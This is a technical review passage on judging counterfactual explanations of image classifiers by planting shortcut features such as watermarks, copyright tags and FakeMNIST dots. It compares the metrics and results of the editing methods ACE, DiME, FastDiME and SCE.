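Researchers can partly make up for the missing ground truth by planting a feature in the training data that predicts the label, such as a mark in the corner. They train a classifier on this data and confirm that it relies on the planted feature. Then they edit test images and measure whether the edits change that feature and leave the rest of the image alone.

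### Confirming that the classifier uses the feature

Planting a feature does not guarantee that the classifier will use it. Delzer and Bender trained classifiers on several datasets in which a shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images. Each training set had 800 images, so only 16 were exceptions. In one dataset, for example, 8 images showed a serious person with a bold watermark and 8 showed a smiling person with a faint one.

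They then tested the classifiers on all four combinations of label and shortcut and averaged the four accuracies. A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so its average is 50% and its accuracy on the worst group is 0%. One that uses only the intended feature should do about equally well in all four.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut | Accuracy with the shortcut intact | Mean of the four groups | Worst group |
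|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| CelebA, smile | Mouth | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| CelebA, blond | Hair colour | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The classifiers for squares and smiles rely almost entirely on the shortcut. The blond-hair classifier relies on it much less, although the correlation in its training data was just as strong. Delzer and Bender had expected this, because a watermark is simpler to recognise than gender, which requires a network to combine signs such as beards, chins and makeup. A researcher who skipped the check might assume that the blond-hair classifier ignores hair, and then give low scores to edits that correctly change the hair colour.

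Rodríguez and colleagues raise a similar objection to the gender test of Singla and colleagues. That test gives an editing method a higher score when its edits change a person's gender more often for the biased smile classifier and less often for the unbiased one. This assumes that the biased classifier always follows the planted link. If it still partly uses the smile, as the one Rodríguez and colleagues trained did, a method that changes the gender every time overstates the bias.

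Group accuracies are indirect evidence because the images in the four groups show different people, but synthetic images allow a direct test. Delzer and Bender generated squares at every combination of foreground and background brightness and ran the classifier on each image. The decision boundary for the classifier in the table was nearly horizontal, so changing the background flipped the label, while changing the small square had little effect.

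The generative model also needs checking. If it learned from the same images as f, it may make the watermark bolder whenever it adds a smile, regardless of what f relies on. Delzer and Bender trained their diffusion model on the biased images. One check is to use the same generative model to explain another classifier, trained on data without the link between smiling and the watermark, and see whether the watermark still changes.

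Rodríguez and colleagues compared DiVE's edits for a biased and an unbiased smile classifier. The edits changed the person's gender along with the smile for the biased classifier but left gender unchanged for the unbiased one. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) describes an experiment that removes a correlation instead of planting one. The classifier distinguished men from women, and the edits tended to give women black hair and men blond hair. The researchers then retrained the classifier without images of blonde women. After that, edits to a woman's portrait changed her hair colour less prominently and altered her fringe and apparent age instead. Hair colour still seemed to play some part, however, and the evidence is only two series of edited portraits.

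### FakeMNIST

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested their metrics on FakeMNIST, a dataset made from the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each image has a random new label from 0 to 9, so a picture of a three may have the label 7. The position of a dot in a strip of ten pixels at the top left of the image marks the label. Since the digit contains no information about the label, any classifier that is right more than 10% of the time on new images must be using the strip. A perfect edit moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged.

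Hvilshøj and colleagues computed the Label Variation Score, the average shift in an oracle's predictions, once for the label in the strip and once for the digit. GEN, the method built on an invertible network, had a high score for the strip and zero for the digit. GB and GL, which search over the pixels, changed the strip less effectively and also altered the digit. The other scores rank GEN first as well:

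| FakeMNIST | GB | GL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 68.1% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Pixel distance (ℓ1 + ℓ2) | 11.6 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| FID with 256 features | 252.5 | 310.0 | 0.12 |
| Oracle score | 88.3% | 55.5% | 99.98% |

On ordinary MNIST, GEN had by far the largest pixel distance, 99.2. On this dataset it has the smallest, because the faithful edit is tiny. If the dot is a single white pixel, moving it changes two values by 1 each, which gives a distance of 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The same edit is therefore valid, realistic, minimal and faithful. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that all the scores behaved as expected on this dataset and suggest reporting all of them on it for new methods. But because the criteria agree on this dataset, it can't be used to determine which score to trust when they conflict.

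It is also unclear whether GB's changes to the digits are errors. GB has no generative model that could add irrelevant features. It follows the classifier's gradients and penalizes every change, so nothing in its objective favors altering a pixel that f ignores. Apparently f does react to faint changes in the digit, even though the digit does not predict the label. GB's edits may therefore accurately reflect irregularities in f while missing the rule that f learned. The test counts only the rule as correct, which is a sensible choice for an engineer but not the only possible one.

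GEN's perfect result may also be due to the classifier it explains, since its invertible network may simply be less sensitive to the digit.

### The copyright tag and the Square dataset

Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts of very different sizes. The copyright tag they added to the CelebA portraits is small, but its appearance and position hardly vary, which makes it easy to learn. In the synthetic dataset Square, four numbers determine each image: the brightness of a small square, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. The correct label depends on whether the small square is brighter than 0.5, but the background brightness correlates with the label and covers far more pixels than the square. An editing method that penalizes changed pixels might therefore prefer to alter the small square even if f relies on the background, and tests on Square should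 reveal this preference.

To measure whether edits change the right feature, Bender and colleagues introduced the *dominant rate*:

DR = R_actual / R_true

The dominant rate is based on which of two competing features has more influence on f, typically the one that covers more pixels. R_true is the share of cases in which this feature prevails, and R_actual is the share of edits that change it. If the background prevails in 80% of cases and 60% of the edits change it, the dominant rate is 60/80, or 75%.

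If every edit changed the background, the rate would be 125%. The ideal is therefore 100%, although Bender and colleagues treat higher values as better. An edit that changes both features also counts fully toward the rate, so the rate has to be read together with a sparsity score.

Another of their criteria is *sufficiency*, which requires an explanation to contain enough information to act on. They measure it as diversity. The method makes two edits of each image, and the vectors Δ₁ and Δ₂ record how each edit differs from the input in the known factors:

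Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

With the factors (mouth, tag), an edit that changes only the tag has the vector (0, 1) and one that changes only the mouth has (1, 0), so their diversity is 1. Two edits that both strengthen the tag have a diversity of 0, even if one strengthens it twice as much. If f responds only to the tag, two faithful edits should both change the tag, so high diversity would be a bad sign. Diversity is desirable only to the extent that f responds to several features.

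Bender and colleagues also tested whether the edits help repair the classifier f. They retrained f with edited images labelled by an oracle, which stands in for a human expert. They call the share of errors that this removes the *gain*. If accuracy on data without the shortcut rises from 60% to 80%, errors fall by half, so the gain is 50%. Each cell in the table gives the dominant rate, diversity and gain, in percent.

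| | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged portraits, ResNet-18 | 70.0; 1.8; 37.8 | 74.7; 0.0; 3.0 | 86.6; 0.1; 8.3 | 81.7; 30.9; 69.6 |
| Tagged portraits, vision transformer | 100.0; 0.5; 16.0 | 87.5; 0.0; −0.4 | 91.7; 0.1; 0.2 | 100.0; 22.7; 30.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 36.7; 0.0; 0.0 | 0.0; 0.4; 9.3 | 7.4; 1.6; −3.3 | 103.9; 95.5; 93.4 |

On the tagged portraits with a ResNet-18, FastDiME had the best dominant rate, but only 14.8% of its flips carried over to a distilled copy of the classifier (the non-adversarial rate), and its edits helped little with the repair. The dominant rates in this row are hard to interpret because Bender and colleagues do not say whether they count the tag or the mouth as the dominant feature.

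On Square, the dominant feature is the background, and the differences are much larger. None of DiME's successful edits counted as changing the background. Only 28.4% of its flips carried over to the distilled copy, so many of them probably exploited noise. ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images, so its dominant rate is based on very few edits, and its gain may be zero only because there was almost nothing to retrain on.

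Bender and colleagues' method, SCE, flipped every image in Square, but two of its scores are hard to reconcile. Since R_actual cannot exceed 100%, a dominant rate of 103.9% means that R_true is at most 96%. A diversity of 95.5% means that the two edits of an image are nearly at right angles on average, so they cannot both mainly change the background. Perhaps the dominant rate covers only one edit from each pair. If it covers both, the background may be the main change in only about half the cases.

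The strongest evidence for this kind of test comes from switching off parts of SCE:

| Square | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Without the diversity component | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Without projection onto realistic images | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| Without the sparsity component | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% |

Without the sparsity component, SCE still flips every image, and nearly all the flips carry over to the distilled copy, so the edits score almost as well on validity as before. But the dominant rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value, which only a test with known features could reveal. This drop is surprising because Bender and colleagues designed Square to catch sparsity penalties that favour small features, and here the penalty seems to have helped SCE find the large feature. They do not explain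 this result.

The experiments did not include a classifier trained on portraits in which the tag and the smile are unrelated. Without this control, we cannot tell how many of the changes to the tag came from the classifier and how many from the diffusion model.

### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender use an oracle trained on unbiased data to separate "true" counterfactuals, which change the mouth, from "false" ones, which change only the watermark. A counterfactual counts as true if the oracle's predicted class also changes, and as false if it stays the same.

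The group accuracies show that their smile classifier relies almost entirely on the watermark, so the false counterfactual is the faithful one. A true counterfactual would wrongly reassure the engineer that the classifier uses the mouth.

The false counterfactuals are also the useful ones for repairing the classifier. Delzer and Bender generated four edits of each image with SCE, gave the false ones their original label and added them to the training data. For example, an image of a serious man with an artificially bold watermark, labelled "not smiling", provides a combination that the training data lacked. They discarded the true counterfactuals, which would mostly have enlarged groups that were already large. For the smile classifier, mean group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%, which is indirect evidence that many of the edits changed the watermark.

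An edit that counts as false has not necessarily changed the watermark, because an edit that adds only adversarial noise also counts as false. An edit that changes both the mouth and the watermark counts as true, even though the watermark is the shortcut. Measuring the watermark's opacity before and after the edit would separate these cases.

Delzer and Bender use the share of true counterfactuals, which they call feedback accuracy, to decide which version of the retrained classifier to keep. This share should rise as the classifier agrees more with the oracle. It would be misleading as a score for comparing editing methods. For a classifier that uses only the watermark, a perfectly faithful method scores 0%, while a method whose generative model always adds a smile along with the watermark scores 100%.

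### New photographs

Even when a classifier has no planted feature, researchers can treat an edit as a hypothesis and test it on new photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues did this with the age and smile classifiers for CelebA-HQ. They noticed that many of ACE's edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. They then photographed one person with and without a frown in the same scene, and the prediction changed from young to old when the person frowned.

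ACE's edits had also linked smiling with high cheekbones and red cheeks. In a test of this link, the smile classifier predicted "smiling" for a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling. Red makeup on the cheeks raised the probability further.

These tests avoid several weaknesses of the scores. The photographs contain no reconstruction errors or invisible noise computed against f, and the tests don't need an attribute oracle to detect a frown. The frown and makeup tests also change one thing about a person and observe the effect on f, which is close to the definition of reliance. The cheekbone test is weaker because people can't change their cheekbones for a photograph, so something else about that face may have caused the error.

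A test on one person is enough to show that a frown can change the prediction, but not how often it does. Even if frowning changed the prediction for only 5% of young people, such a test would still succeed one time in twenty. If ten out of ten people were classified as old when they frowned, rates below 74% could be rejected at the usual 5% significance level. Someone whom f only just classified as young might be reclassified after any small change of expression or camera angle, so repeated photographs with a neutral face would be a useful control.

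The successes also cannot be used to estimate how often ACE's edits are right, because Jeanneret and colleagues chose the two hypotheses after browsing the edits and report no hypotheses that failed. They did not test other editing methods in the same way, so DiME's edits might have suggested the same features. A stricter study would list the features suggested by several methods in advance, mix in some that no method suggested, and photograph a group of people with and without each one. This works for frowns, glasses and makeup, but not for age or bone structure.

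A real photograph may also fail to isolate the feature. Frowning lowers the eyebrows, narrows the eyes and creates lines on the forehead. An age classifier might respond only to the lines, in which case the explanation "frowning" would correctly predict its behaviour but describe the feature it uses imprecisely.

### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

In the paper that introduced DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues object to tests like the one in which every smiling person is male, because the planted correlation is perfect and involves only two attributes. In CelebA, many attributes correlate with each other to different degrees. A method that finds one perfect shortcut may not be able to identify which of several weak ones a classifier uses.

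Their alternative, Correlation Difference, uses these natural correlations but compares the edits with the dataset, not the classifier. With planted features, researchers can find out what the classifier relies on, but the situation is artificial.

Later experiments partly address the objection's first point. Besides the datasets in which the shortcut agrees with the label 98% of the time, Delzer and Bender built versions in which it is evenly split in one class and nearly constant in the other. This lowers the strength of the Pearson correlation between label and shortcut from 0.96 to 0.55. They also used Follicles, a medical dataset in which size is a shortcut that nobody planted. The task is to tell early-stage ovarian follicles from growing ones by their cell layers, but 83% of the early ones are small and 80% of the growing ones are large, a correlation of 0.62.

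Applying the gain formula to their mean group accuracies shows what share of the errors SCE's edits helped to remove:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Correlation 0.96 | Correlation 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 89% | 73% |
| CelebA, smile | Watermark | 58% | 67% |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast | 52% | 0% |
| CelebA, blond | Gender | 23% | 46% |

For Follicles the figure is 41%. The repair works best on the fully synthetic images and less well where the shortcut is a natural feature, so a result on squares would overestimate the benefit for tissue samples. A weaker correlation does not consistently make the repair harder, since two of the four datasets improve more at 0.55. The shortcut's complexity may matter at least as much as the strength of its correlation. A small gain does not prove that the edits missed the shortcut, because the gain also depends on the retraining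 and on how biased the classifier was initially.

For comparisons between editing methods, the evidence is less encouraging. Bender and colleagues also tested their four methods on Camelyon17, in a version in which all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The correlation is artificial, but the differences in colour between the hospitals are real. SCE has the highest gain on every dataset, although its developers also chose the criteria and the tests. The best of the other three changes each time:

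| Gain | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged portraits, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Square | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% |

If the ranking of methods on one planted feature does not predict their ranking on another, it is unlikely to reliably predict their ranking on subtle natural features. Some of the differences between rankings may come from tuning, since ACE's flip rate ranges from 3.4% on Square to 56.5% on Camelyon17.

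Natural shortcuts are also harder to recognise in an edit. Researchers know where the copyright tag is and can measure whether it has changed. If a classifier for blond hair uses gender, the edit may alter the chin, eyebrows and makeup, and someone has to notice that these changes all relate to gender. For an ordinary smile classifier, some of SCE's edits covered the smile with heavy makeup, and others drew a dark outline around the face without touching the mouth. Bender and colleagues present these as two ways to reduce the smile, but nobody planted either feature, so a separate test is still needed to check whether the classifier relies on them.

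Failure on a planted feature is probably more informative than success. If a well-tuned method cannot reveal a conspicuous tag that almost completely determines the classifier's output, there is little reason to trust it to reveal a faint texture that is one influence among many. Failure is weaker evidence when the method flips almost no labels, as with ACE on Square, or when its generative model cannot draw the planted feature, because the method might then do better on ordinary photographs.
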